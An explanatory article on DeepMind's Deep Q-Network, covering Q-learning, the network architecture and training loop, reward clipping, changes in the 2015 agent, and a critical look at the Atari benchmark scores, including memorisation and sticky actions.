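# Deep Q-Networks: learning to act from pixels with Q-learning and a neural network

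## What problem was the Deep Q-Network built to solve?

A Deep Q-Network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates how much future reward each available action will bring. The program using it plays by picking the action with the highest estimate. DeepMind, an AI company in London, introduced the method in December 2013. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) showed that one network design could learn seven Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the changes in the score. A 2015 study in *Nature* covered 49 games.

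Most of the ideas behind the Deep Q-Network were old. Its learning rule, Q-learning, dates from 1989, and a neural network was playing strong backgammon by the early 1990s. But nobody had got Q-learning to work with a neural network on raw images, and by 2013 most of the field had turned to simpler methods.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for tasks in which a program makes a series of decisions, each of which affects what comes next. Murphy (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning* as a loop between an agent, which acts, and an environment, which responds.

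In Seaquest, one of the seven games, the player steers a submarine, fires torpedoes at enemies, picks up swimmers and has to surface before the air runs out. The agent is the program that plays, and the environment is the game, running in a software copy of the Atari 2600 console. At each time step the agent sends an action, one of at most 18 combinations of joystick position and button, and the environment returns a new screen and a reward, which is the change in the score. The reward is zero on most steps and positive when, say, a torpedo hits.

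The state is the information the agent uses to choose an action. A single screen is not enough, because a still picture does not show which way a torpedo is moving, so Mnih and colleagues formally define the state as the whole sequence of screens and actions so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

Grabbing points now is not always good play. Heading for the surface may earn nothing for many steps, yet a submarine that stays down loses every point it could have scored later. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

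R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. At 0.99, the value in the 2015 agent, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, while at 0.9 it keeps almost none.

### Q-learning with a table

The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. An agent with these values could act without further planning by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

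Action values obey an identity, the Bellman equation. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows, averaged over any chance in the game. In symbols, with s′ for the next state and a′ for the actions available there:

Q(s,a) = E[ r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) ]

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins devised, turns this identity into a procedure. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action, and fills it with arbitrary numbers to begin with. After each step it computes a target from what just happened, r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′), and moves the old entry part of the way towards it:

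Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α · [ r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The step size α sets how far the entry moves. Suppose the old entry is 2, the agent receives a reward of 1, the best entry for the next state is 3, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, which exceeds the old entry by 1.7. Since α is 0.5, the entry rises by half of that, 0.85, to 2.85.

The gap of 1.7 is called the temporal-difference error, or TD error. Only the reward of 1 in the target came from the game. The 3 is another estimate from the same table, and it may be wrong. Updating one estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn after every step without waiting for the game to end. Value spreads backwards from a reward one step at a time, first to the action just before it and then, on a later visit, to the action before that. Errors in the estimates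 spread backwards in the same way.

The Q-learning target uses the highest estimated value among the next actions, whichever action the agent actually takes. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, meaning that the table can estimate the value of playing well from data produced by playing badly. This lets the agent explore as it learns, which it needs to do because an agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate might never discover that another was better. The usual way to explore is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

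When Q-learning stores its values in a table, the entries are guaranteed to converge to the true action values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

### Why a table fails on a screen

An Atari screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and each pixel takes one of 128 colours, which allows more than 10^70,000 different pictures. Games show only a tiny fraction of them, but a table of Q-values would still be too large if it listed the states of the console's memory instead. That memory is only 128 bytes, but it can hold about 10^308 different patterns.

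Mnih and colleagues call the tabular approach "totally impractical" because it estimates each state separately, "without any generalisation". This is a bigger problem than the size of the table. If one fish moves by one pixel, the table treats the result as a new state, for which it has no estimate. Because each state is a whole history, an agent would almost never encounter the same one twice.

The alternative is a function approximator, a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in a description of the state and outputs estimated values. Training changes the weights to move the output towards the target. Since every state shares the same weights, an update for one state also shifts the estimates for others. This allows the approximator to generalise, but it also means that an update can spoil estimates that were right.

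The simplest approximator is linear. It computes a weighted sum of features that a person has chosen, such as "there is something green in this part of the screen". A neural network passes its input through several layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step after each, so it can form its own features. A neural network that estimates action values is called a Q-network.

A convolutional network is the natural choice for images. Its first layer has small filters, each a grid of weights covering a patch of a few pixels. Each filter slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, producing a map of where its pattern occurs. The next layer applies filters to those maps, so it responds to arrangements of patterns. Because a filter uses the same weights everywhere, a network that has learned to detect an enemy on the left of the screen can also detect it on the right.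 By 2013 such networks had transformed computer vision, where they learned from large sets of images that people had labelled.

### What had worked before 2013

Reinforcement learning with a neural network had one famous success, TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM. Backgammon has over 10^20 positions. Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that the network estimated the expected outcome from a position. The program played both sides, scored every position that a legal move could reach and chose the best. After each move it adjusted the weights to bring the previous prediction closer to the new one, and at the end of the game it used the actual result in place of a new prediction.

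A TD-Gammon network with 40 hidden units started from random weights, took only the positions of the checkers as input, and reached the level of Tesauro's earlier program Neurogammon after 200,000 games of self-play. Neurogammon had learned from expert games and used features that encoded expert concepts. Self-play on the raw board was not enough to play near the level of the world's best, so the strongest versions of TD-Gammon added Neurogammon's features and a shallow search. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

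Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. Tesauro had suggested that the dice helped. They lead the program to positions it would not otherwise visit, help even randomly played games finish, and make the value of a position change smoothly, which makes it easier to learn.

In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996), Pollack and Blair took the doubt further by training a network of nearly 4,000 weights without temporal-difference learning. They added random noise to the weights, had the altered network play the current champion, and shifted the champion slightly towards any challenger that won. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a benchmark program of Tesauro's. Pollack and Blair credited TD-Gammon's success to backgammon and self-play rather than its learning method.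 In the longer version, *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), they acknowledged that temporal-difference learning had given "some advantage".

That concession was too small. *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* (Tesauro, 1998) reports that Tesauro's own 1992 network of the same size won nearly 56% of its games against Pubeval. He put the difference at 400 to 550 rating points, about the gap between an average human player and a world-class one. When he repeated the random-change experiment, the weights stayed so small that the network behaved like a linear formula. So the learning method did matter, at least to how well the program played, but it was still unclear why it had not carried over to other games.

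TD-Gammon also had the rules of backgammon programmed in, so it could compute the position each move led to and needed only the value of that position. An Atari agent that observes only the screen cannot do this, so it has to learn the values of actions.

Researchers had also found cases in which value estimates diverge when Q-learning uses a nonlinear approximator, and most of the field settled on linear ones, which have better convergence guarantees. By 2013, newer methods had partly solved this problem, but not for a nonlinear network that was also learning how to act. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that games researchers widely thought neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful, and that the Master's theses of many students who tried them anyway had supported this view.

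A few researchers kept working on Q-learning with neural networks. In work on robots from the early 1990s, Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay, later adopted by DQN, in which the agent stores past transitions and trains on them again. His networks were small, and their input was a short list of numbers rather than an image. In 2005 Martin Riedmiller, later one of the DQN authors, published neural fitted Q-iteration (NFQ). Earlier programs had changed the weights after every step. NFQ gathered a set of transitions, used the current network to compute a target for each, and fitted a network to that fixed set as an ordinary supervised problem. It then computed new targets and repeated the process.

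Working on the whole batch at once made learning much more stable, but it took a lot of computation. According to Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, the original method threw the network away after each round and trained a new one from scratch, for about 300 passes over the data. This was practical on small control problems because the networks had only two hidden layers of 20 units. On the million frames that the 2013 agent kept in memory, one round would mean processing 300 million training examples. Lange and colleagues also concede that the results were hard to reproduce and that users often had to pick out the good controllers by hand.

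NFQ had even handled images, though indirectly. A separate network first learned to compress each image into a few numbers, which NFQ then used as input. But that network was trained to reconstruct the image, so it could lose a torpedo that covers only a few pixels, which hardly affects the reconstruction but may decide the game.

### Atari before DQN

Free software made Atari games a convenient test in 2012. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) gave an Atari emulator a common interface through which any program could read the screen and score and control the joystick. They wanted tasks that were varied, interesting to people, and not designed by the researchers whose programs would be tested on them. Commercial games from the 1970s and 1980s fit these criteria fairly well, and the emulator could run them at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times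 normal speed. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) later counted DQN among the platform's high-profile successes.

Bellemare and colleagues also published the first broad set of results. Their learning agents used linear approximators on hand-designed features, trained with Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next. The simplest feature set divided the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and recorded which of the 128 colours appeared in each, giving 28,672 yes-or-no features. A weighted sum of these cannot assign extra value to a green object being next to a red one, so another set, BASS, added every pair of features. BASS used only eight colours to limit the number of pairs to about 1.6 million, since the full palette would have given over 400 million.

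They tuned the agents on five games and then ran them on 50 others. In 40 of the 55 games, learning beat the simple baselines, which included random play and repeating a single action. Some of the margins were small. In Seaquest, the best learner averaged 665 points, compared with 451 for a policy that repeated one fixed action 95% of the time and 108 for random play. No feature set did well on every game. They judged Montezuma's Revenge, which seems to call for long-range planning, to be far beyond their methods.

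These agents also relied on hand-designed image processing. Mnih and colleagues point out that the designers subtracted the background of each game and gave every colour its own channel. Many Atari games draw each type of object in its own colour, so this comes close to giving the agent a map of the objects. A rival approach, HyperNEAT, evolved a separate network for each game, and its strategies relied on the game unfolding identically every time.

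### Three obstacles for deep learning

Mnih and colleagues wanted an agent that could learn without hand-made features. It would receive only the video, the reward, a signal that the game had ended and the list of possible actions, and the same network design would have to work for every game. A convolutional network was the obvious replacement for the features, but the researchers named three ways in which reinforcement learning does not meet the conditions under which such networks had succeeded.

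One difficulty is that a game-playing agent gets much less feedback than a network that classifies photographs, which is given the right answer for every training picture. The agent gets only a single number, which is often zero, often noisy, and may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it. Bootstrapping gets around this by using the network's own output to compute the training targets, but those targets then shift whenever its weights change.

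Most deep learning methods also assume that training examples are independent. Successive frames of Seaquest are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order repeats almost the same example many times, with the same error each time.

The third obstacle is that the data change as the agent learns. A supervised classifier trains on the same photographs however good it becomes, but here the agent's policy determines what it sees next. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent that currently estimates moving left to be its best action, so its training examples come mostly from the left-hand side. If an update makes moving right look better, the examples switch sides too. This feedback loop can leave the network stuck with a poor strategy or cause it to diverge.

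## How does the 2013 algorithm turn pixels into actions?

The 2013 agent consists of a Q-network, which turns the latest screens into action values, and a short training loop, which adjusts the network's weights using transitions from the agent's memory.

### From a frame to an estimate

The emulator draws each frame of a game such as Seaquest as a 210 × 160 colour image. Mnih and colleagues convert it to greyscale, shrink it to 110 × 84, and cut out an 84 × 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. They crop it because the code that ran convolutions on their graphics card accepted only square images. These steps reduce the frame from 100,800 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel) to 7,056. The greyscale conversion also makes objects of equal brightness but different colours harder to tell apart.

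The agent then stacks the frame with the three before it, so the network receives 84 × 84 × 4 numbers and can detect movement. The stack stands in for the full history of the game because the network needs an input of fixed size. The agent receives only every fourth frame the emulator draws. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, their account of rebuilding the 2015 agent, stress that the stack holds the last four frames the agent received. It therefore spans 13 emulator frames, or about a fifth of a second. An enemy that left the screen before then does not appear in the input.

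The first layer of the network has 16 filters, each covering a patch of 8 × 8 pixels across all four frames, so a filter can respond to a moving edge as well as a still one. The filters move four pixels at a time (a stride of 4), which gives 20 × 20 positions. A rectifier then replaces any negative result with zero. The second layer applies 32 filters of 4 × 4 to the first layer's output with a stride of 2, and produces 32 maps of 9 × 9. Each number in these maps depends on a patch of 20 × 20 pixels in the input.

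A hidden layer of 256 units follows. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all 2,592 numbers from the second layer, so this is the first layer that can combine something at the top of the screen, such as the surface in Seaquest, with a submarine at the bottom. The output layer computes one weighted sum of the 256 units for each action, without a rectifier because action values can be negative. The number of actions ranges from 4 to 18 depending on the game. With four actions, the network has 677,172 weights, including one constant (a bias) per filter or unit.

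| Layer | Size of its output | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 filters of 8 × 8, stride 4 | 20 × 20 × 16 | 4,112 |
| 32 filters of 4 × 4, stride 2 | 9 × 9 × 32 | 8,224 |
| Hidden layer | 256 | 663,808 |
| Output layer | 4 | 1,028 |
| Total | | 677,172 |

About 98% of the weights are in the hidden layer. The first layer has fewer than 1% of them but does more than half of the arithmetic, because it reuses its filters at 400 positions.

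Mnih and colleagues designed the network to take only the state s as input and output Q(s,a) for every action a in one pass. NFQ, the batch method from 2005, took both the state and the action as input and output a single value, so comparing 18 actions that way takes 18 passes. A pass through the 2013 network takes about 3 million multiplications, nearly all of them before the output layer, so an extra action adds only 256. If the action were an input, each extra action could add another 3 million.

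The network computes the values of all actions in one forward pass, which saves computation both when the agent chooses a move and in training, where each target needs the highest value in the next state. For 32 transitions from a game with 18 actions, finding those maxima takes 32 passes instead of 576, one for each action in each state.

### The loss and its gradient

Training needs a measure of how wrong the estimates are. Let θ stand for all the weights together, and Q(s,a;θ) for the network's output for action a in state s. The loss is the average squared gap between target and output:

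L(θ) = E[ ( y − Q(s,a;θ) )² ], where y = r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′;θ_prev)

The average runs over transitions from the agent's own play. θ_prev stands for the weights from the previous round of training, which stay fixed while θ changes. For a single transition, the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) is

∇L(θ) = −2 · ( y − Q(s,a;θ) ) · ∇Q(s,a;θ)

Gradient descent moves the weights a short way down this slope. With the factor of 2 absorbed into the step size α, the update is

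θ ← θ + α · ( y − Q(s,a;θ) ) · ∇Q(s,a;θ)

Mnih and colleagues leave out the −2 from the printed gradient, so their formula already gives the direction of the update. The expression in brackets is the TD error from the tabular rule. The tabular rule uses this error to change one table entry, while the network's update uses it to change every weight in proportion to how strongly that weight affects the output for action a.

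The target y also contains an output of the network, so it depends on weights too, but the gradient above treats y as a constant. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that methods that do this are called semi-gradient methods because they use only part of the true gradient.

The algorithm uses a semi-gradient, which is only the part of the gradient that changes the estimate for the current state. Suppose that estimate is 3.0 and the target is 3.475. Following the full gradient would narrow the gap partly by raising the estimate for the current state and partly by lowering the estimate for the next state. But collecting a reward on the way to the next state doesn't make that state worse. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) explains that value should flow backwards in time, so a reward should not alter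 the value of any state that comes after it. Semi-gradient methods converge less reliably than true gradient methods, although they generally work well in practice.

### The algorithm, line by line

Mnih and colleagues' pseudocode, Algorithm 1, has two nested loops. The outer loop runs over episodes, each one a game, and the inner loop runs over time steps.

1. Create a replay memory D with room for N transitions. In the experiments N is one million.
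2. Give the Q-network random weights. Its estimates mean nothing yet.
3. At the start of each episode, take the first screen x₁ and preprocess it into the first input, φ₁. The function φ does the greyscaling, shrinking, cropping and stacking.
4. At each time step t, choose an action. With probability ε, pick one at random. Otherwise run φₜ through the network and take the action with the highest output.
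5. Carry out the action in the emulator, and observe the reward rₜ and the new screen xₜ₊₁.
6. Add the action and the new screen to the history, and preprocess the result into φₜ₊₁.
7. Store the transition (φₜ, aₜ, rₜ, φₜ₊₁) in D. Once D is full, each new transition overwrites the oldest.
8. Draw a random set of transitions, called a minibatch, from D.
9. Compute a target y for each one. If the episode ended there, y is just the reward r. Otherwise y = r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(φ′,a′;θ), where φ′ is the stored next input.
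10. Take one step of gradient descent on the squared errors ( y − Q(φ,a;θ) )².

Steps 4 to 10 repeat until the game ends, and then the next episode begins.

The agent plays in steps 4 to 7, and the network learns in steps 8 to 10. The agent's newest transition goes into the memory, but it will almost certainly not be in the next training minibatch. That minibatch mixes old transitions from many games, which keeps the network from training on long runs of nearly identical frames.

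Step 9 computes the targets with θ, the current weights, which step 10 then changes, so the targets shift with every update. The loss in the previous section allowed for older weights, but here they are older by one update at most. The 2013 agent has no target network, which many summaries of DQN, including the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), list among the method's main innovations. The 2015 agent introduced it to keep the targets fixed for longer.

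### One update by hand

Suppose that, in a game with four actions, step 8 draws a transition where the agent fired and scored 7 points. The training procedure clips rewards, so the 7 counts as 1. The network's estimates for the four actions in the next state are 2.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.5.

The calculation also needs a discount factor, for which the 2013 paper gives no value. The usual figure of 0.99 comes from the 2015 paper by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. With it, the target is

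y = 1 + 0.99 × 2.5 = 3.475

The network's current estimate for firing in the stored state is 3.0, so the TD error is 0.475. The gradient step adjusts the weights to raise this output slightly towards 3.475. The other three outputs have no error because the transition contains no evidence about actions the agent did not try. They will probably shift anyway, since all four outputs share the hidden layer and the filters.

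When a game ends, there is no next state to value, so the target is just the reward and includes no estimate. If the game had ended with that shot, the target would be 1, the TD error would be 1 − 3.0 = −2.0, and the estimate of 3.0 would fall.

### The settings and the reasons for them

Mnih and colleagues used the same settings for all seven games, except for one difference in frame skipping. The agent normally chooses an action on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats that action in between. Running the emulator for one frame takes much less computation than choosing an action, so skipping lets the agent play roughly four times as many games in the same time. Machado and colleagues add that frame skipping simplifies the learning problem. The Atari runs at 60 frames a second, so the agent normally makes 15 decisions a second, and a hundred steps of discounting cover less than seven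 seconds of play.

Space Invaders was the exception, because the lasers were invisible when the agent received only every fourth frame. The Atari 2600 could display only a limited number of moving objects at once, so some games draw certain objects only on even frames and other objects only on odd frames. The image on a 1970s television faded slowly enough to hide the flicker. An agent that receives every fourth frame gets only even frames or only odd frames, so it can miss an object completely. For this game Mnih and colleagues used every third frame, which alternates between odd and even.

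The agent explores with the ε-greedy rule. ε, the probability of choosing a random action, starts at 1, falls linearly to 0.1 over the first million frames, and stays there. Random play does little harm at the start, when the network's estimates are arbitrary, and it fills the memory with varied transitions. Later, the agent needs to play its best to reach the harder parts of a game. Even so, with ε at 0.1 it still makes a random choice 1.5 times a second on average.

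Each gradient step uses a minibatch of 32 transitions. This gives a less noisy gradient than a single transition would, and unlike with NFQ's full batches, the computation per step doesn't grow with the number of stored transitions. RMSProp, a variant of gradient descent, scales each weight's step by dividing its gradient by a running average of the gradient's recent magnitude.

The memory holds the million most recent frames. At one byte per pixel, a million frames of 7,056 pixels take about 7 gigabytes if the program stores each frame once and assembles the stacks when it needs them. Saving the full stacks before and after every action would take eight times as much. If the program adds one transition and trains on 32 at every step, as in Algorithm 1, it uses each transition about 32 times on average before overwriting it, whereas plain Q-learning uses each transition once. Mnih and colleagues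 acknowledge that the memory is crude, because it treats all transitions as equally important and always discards the oldest, however useful it is.

Training lasted 10 million frames per game. That is about 46 hours of play if the count includes every frame the emulator drew, or nearly eight days if it includes only those the agent received. The 2013 paper does not specify which. Computing time probably limited the length of training, since 50,000 updates took roughly half an hour.

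### What reward clipping hides

Games award points on very different scales. In Pong each point scored or lost gives a reward of 1 or −1, while other games hand out hundreds of points at a time. The size of the reward affects the TD error and therefore the size of each weight change, so a step size that suits one game may be far too large for another. Earlier agents divided every reward by the first non-zero reward in the game, assuming it was typical. Mnih and colleagues instead turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1 during training, and left zeros unchanged. They still measured the agent's final performance in real points.

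In the worked update, the raw reward of 7 would have given a target of 9.475 and an error of 6.475, more than 13 times the error with the clipped reward. Clipping also limits the return to 100, the sum of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, because each reward is at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99.

With clipped rewards, the agent learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size, which Mnih and colleagues noted could hurt performance. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) examines how much difference clipping makes. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points and a pellet only a small fraction of that, but after clipping both are worth 1.

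"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" (2016) replaced reward clipping with Pop-Art, which keeps the real rewards and rescales the targets as learning goes on. The paper tested Pop-Art on 57 games with Double DQN, a later variant of the algorithm. Across 95% of the games, the typical size of the gradient ranged over more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards, almost four with clipped rewards, and less than two with Pop-Art. This supports the original reason for clipping, since no single step size could have suited all the games with raw rewards and no rescaling.

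With Pop-Art, the agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent, which learned from real rewards, went straight for the mothership, which is worth a lot of points and leads to the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and scored higher. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor, which makes both agents ignore anything more than about a dozen seconds ahead. Across 57 games, Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32, and the median score rose by only 0.4 percentage points.

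Clipping rewards changed the agent's objective, but this did little harm on most Atari games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes this to the design of many of these games, which happens to suit adding up rewards without regard to their size. Other tasks may not suit this approach. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), several later large-scale Atari agents went back to unclipped rewards and compressed the targets with a function that shrinks large values.

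### What the 2015 agent changed

The agent in the *Nature* paper kept the minibatch size, the million-frame memory, the ε schedule and the clipped rewards. These are the main differences:

| | 2013 agent | 2015 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a frame | Greyscale, shrink, crop to 84 × 84 | Brightest value of each pixel over two frames, then brightness only, rescaled to 84 × 84 |
| Convolutional layers | 16 filters of 8 × 8, 32 of 4 × 4 | 32 of 8 × 8, 64 of 4 × 4, 64 of 3 × 3 |
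| Hidden units | 256 | 512 |
| Weights with four actions | About 677,000 | About 1.69 million |
| Weights behind the targets | Current | Separate target network |
| TD error | Unclipped | Clipped to between −1 and 1 |
| Frame skipping | Every 4th frame, or 3rd in Space Invaders | Every 4th frame in all games |
| Training frames | 10 million | 50 million |

The new preprocessing solved the laser problem by taking the pixel-by-pixel maximum of two successive frames. An object visible in either frame remains visible in the result, so Space Invaders no longer needed its own setting.

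The target network is a copy of the Q-network that supplies the next-state values in the targets. The program copies the current Q-network into it every C updates and keeps it fixed in between. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 10,000 as an example of C. In the worked update, the values 2.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.5 would come from this older copy, while the estimate of 3.0 would come from the current network.

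Error clipping limits how far one surprising transition can move the weights. The 0.475 in the example is unaffected, but the −2.0 at the end of the game counts as −1 in the gradient. This is equivalent to using a squared loss for small errors and an absolute-value loss for errors beyond 1. Error clipping is separate from reward clipping, since errors can be large even when every reward is 1 or less.

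For the 2015 agent, a frame clearly means one that the agent received, because Mnih and colleagues equate 50 million frames with about 38 days of play, which is correct only if they count that way. The emulator drew four times as many frames, 200 million. Mnih and colleagues chose the settings by an informal search on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider) and kept them fixed for the other games. A systematic search would have taken too much computation.

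Some of the changes are easy to miss in the published description, and Roderick and colleagues found several of them in the released code. Before the first gradient step, the agent plays at random for 50,000 steps so that the network does not overfit to its earliest experience. Each game starts with a random number of idle actions, from 0 to 30, which varies the frames that the agent receives. The network takes a gradient step after every fourth action, rather than after every action as in Algorithm 1. This cuts the replay ratio, the number of updates per step of new experience, from 1 to 1/4, so the agent uses each transition about eight times instead of 32. The optimiser also differs from standard RMSProp. When Roderick and colleagues used the standard form, they had to reduce the step size from 0.00025 to 0.00005.

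The 2015 agent also treated the loss of a life as the end of an episode during training. The target is then the reward alone, as in the worked update, as though no further points were possible. This gives the agent a strong reason to stay alive. Roderick and colleagues compared training with and without this rule on two games. In Breakout, the agent with the rule learned faster early on. The agent without it caught up about halfway through training, but its scores varied more. In Seaquest, the agent with the rule did much better throughout.

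The rule's drawbacks are that it relies on a life counter, which is extra information about the game, and that it prevents the agent from learning how much losing a life reduces its future score. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software framework for such experiments, reports that the rule helped in some of the simpler games but cites earlier work in which it hurt performance in others. The framework leaves the rule off by default. Machado and colleagues recommend that training episodes end only when the game is over.

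## What did the Atari experiments find, and how far can the scores be trusted?

With the settings fixed, Mnih and colleagues trained the 2013 agent on Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, with a new network for each game. They then let the agent play for a fixed number of steps with ε at 0.05, so about one action in twenty was random, and averaged its scores. Bellemare and colleagues had tested their linear agents in the same way.

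### Seven games in 2013

The comparison included two earlier learning methods, Sarsa and Contingency. The Sarsa scores come from Bellemare's linear agents, using whichever hand-designed feature set did best on each game. Contingency uses the same approach with extra features that mark the parts of the screen the player controls. Mnih and colleagues also recorded an expert human player's median score after about two hours on each game.

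The last column of the table is the human-normalised score, which makes games with different scoring systems comparable. Random play counts as 0% and the human player as 100%:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

| Game | Random play | Sarsa | Contingency | 2013 agent | Human | Agent, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 996 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
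| Breakout | 1.2 | 5.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Enduro | 0 | 129 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −19 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 614 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 665 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 268 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |

The agent beat both earlier learning methods on all seven games. In Pong it won nearly every point, where they had lost nearly every point, and on the other six games it at least doubled the better of their two scores. It also beat the human player on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. On Beam Rider it got a little over half the human player's score, which Mnih and colleagues generously describe as close to human performance. It scored far below the human player on Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which they attribute to the longer-term strategies those games require.

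"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2013) claimed the best results to date on six of the seven games. The exception was Space Invaders, where HyperNEAT, which evolves a network for each game, did better. Its stronger version used a hand-built detector for the objects on the screen and scored 1,720 points, while the 2013 agent averaged 581 and reached 1,075 in its best game. On the other six games, the agent's average beat HyperNEAT's best score, though only by 20 to 19 in Pong and 1,952 to 1,800 in Q\*bert.

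Mnih and colleagues compared their agent's average score with HyperNEAT's single highest-scoring game, which favoured HyperNEAT. They counted only one game for HyperNEAT because its strategies earned the same score every time, whereas their own agent had to cope with random moves.

### What an average hides

The agent scored lower than the human player on four of the seven games, even though its mean human-normalised score was 143%. Breakout alone contributes more than half of the sum of the seven scores, and without it the mean falls to 73%.

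An average like this also gives too much weight to gains on games where the agent is already far ahead. Doubling its Breakout score would raise the mean to about 223%, while going from 6% to full human level on Seaquest would raise it to only 156%.

The median is 53%, the Beam Rider score. Breakout doesn't distort it, but it doesn't show how large the failures were. It would still be 53% if the agent had played Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders no better than at random.

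### Forty-nine games in 2015

For the *Nature* paper, Mnih and colleagues trained the 2015 agent on the 49 games for which earlier methods had published results. They compared it with a professional games tester, who used the same emulator at normal speed with the sound off and could not pause, save or reload. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 scored games of up to five minutes. The agent played 30 games of up to five minutes with ε at 0.05, each after a random number of idle actions.

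Random play again set the zero point of the normalised score. The random player chose an action ten times a second, about as fast as a person can press the fire button. When Mnih and colleagues let the random player act 60 times a second instead, DQN's normalised score changed by more than 5% on only six games, and DQN was well ahead of the human tester on all six.

The agent beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of the 49 games, and on 29 it reached at least 75% of the tester's score. The paper's title, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, uses "human-level" to mean this 75% threshold. Results ranged from far above the tester on Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout to no progress on Montezuma's Revenge. River Raid is among the 20 games below the threshold, although the paper gives it as an example of a game in which the agent excels.

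Space Invaders and Q\*bert had passed the 75% mark since 2013, but Seaquest was still ninth from the bottom. Seaquest was also one of the five games Mnih and colleagues used to choose the settings. Tuning may have helped the agent on these games, and it passed 75% on the other four, but leaving out all five hardly changes the overall result. The agent reached 75% on 25 of the remaining 44 games, or 57%, compared with 59% of the full set.

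The agent's 38 days of play come to more than 900 hours, about 450 times as much practice as the tester had. "Human-level" therefore describes how well the agent played after training, not how quickly it learned.

### Could the agent have memorised the games?

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and in the original Arcade Learning Environment each game always starts in the same state, so the same actions always produce the same result. A program can therefore score well by finding a good sequence of button presses and repeating it, without using the screen images.

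Machado and colleagues tested how far memorization can go with a program they call the Brute. It stores every sequence of actions and screens it has encountered in a tree, along with the rewards that followed. Because the game repeats exactly, the Brute needs to try an action only once at a given point to record what it leads to. It follows the best path found so far and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one. It learns nothing that it could apply to a new situation. Yet in an earlier test, an early version beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

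The proposed remedy, called sticky actions, makes the emulator ignore the agent's new action and repeat the previous one with probability 0.25 at every frame. If the agent chooses a new action every four frames, that action still almost always takes effect, since the chance that all four frames repeat the old one is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. But the agent cannot know on which frame the new action will take effect, so a memorised sequence soon fails.

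Machado and colleagues preferred sticky actions to replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, because a single wrong hop in Q\*bert can send the player off the pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can switch to a different action, which will probably take effect in time.

They ran the Brute and DQN on five games with and without sticky actions, for 50 million frames each:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
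|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

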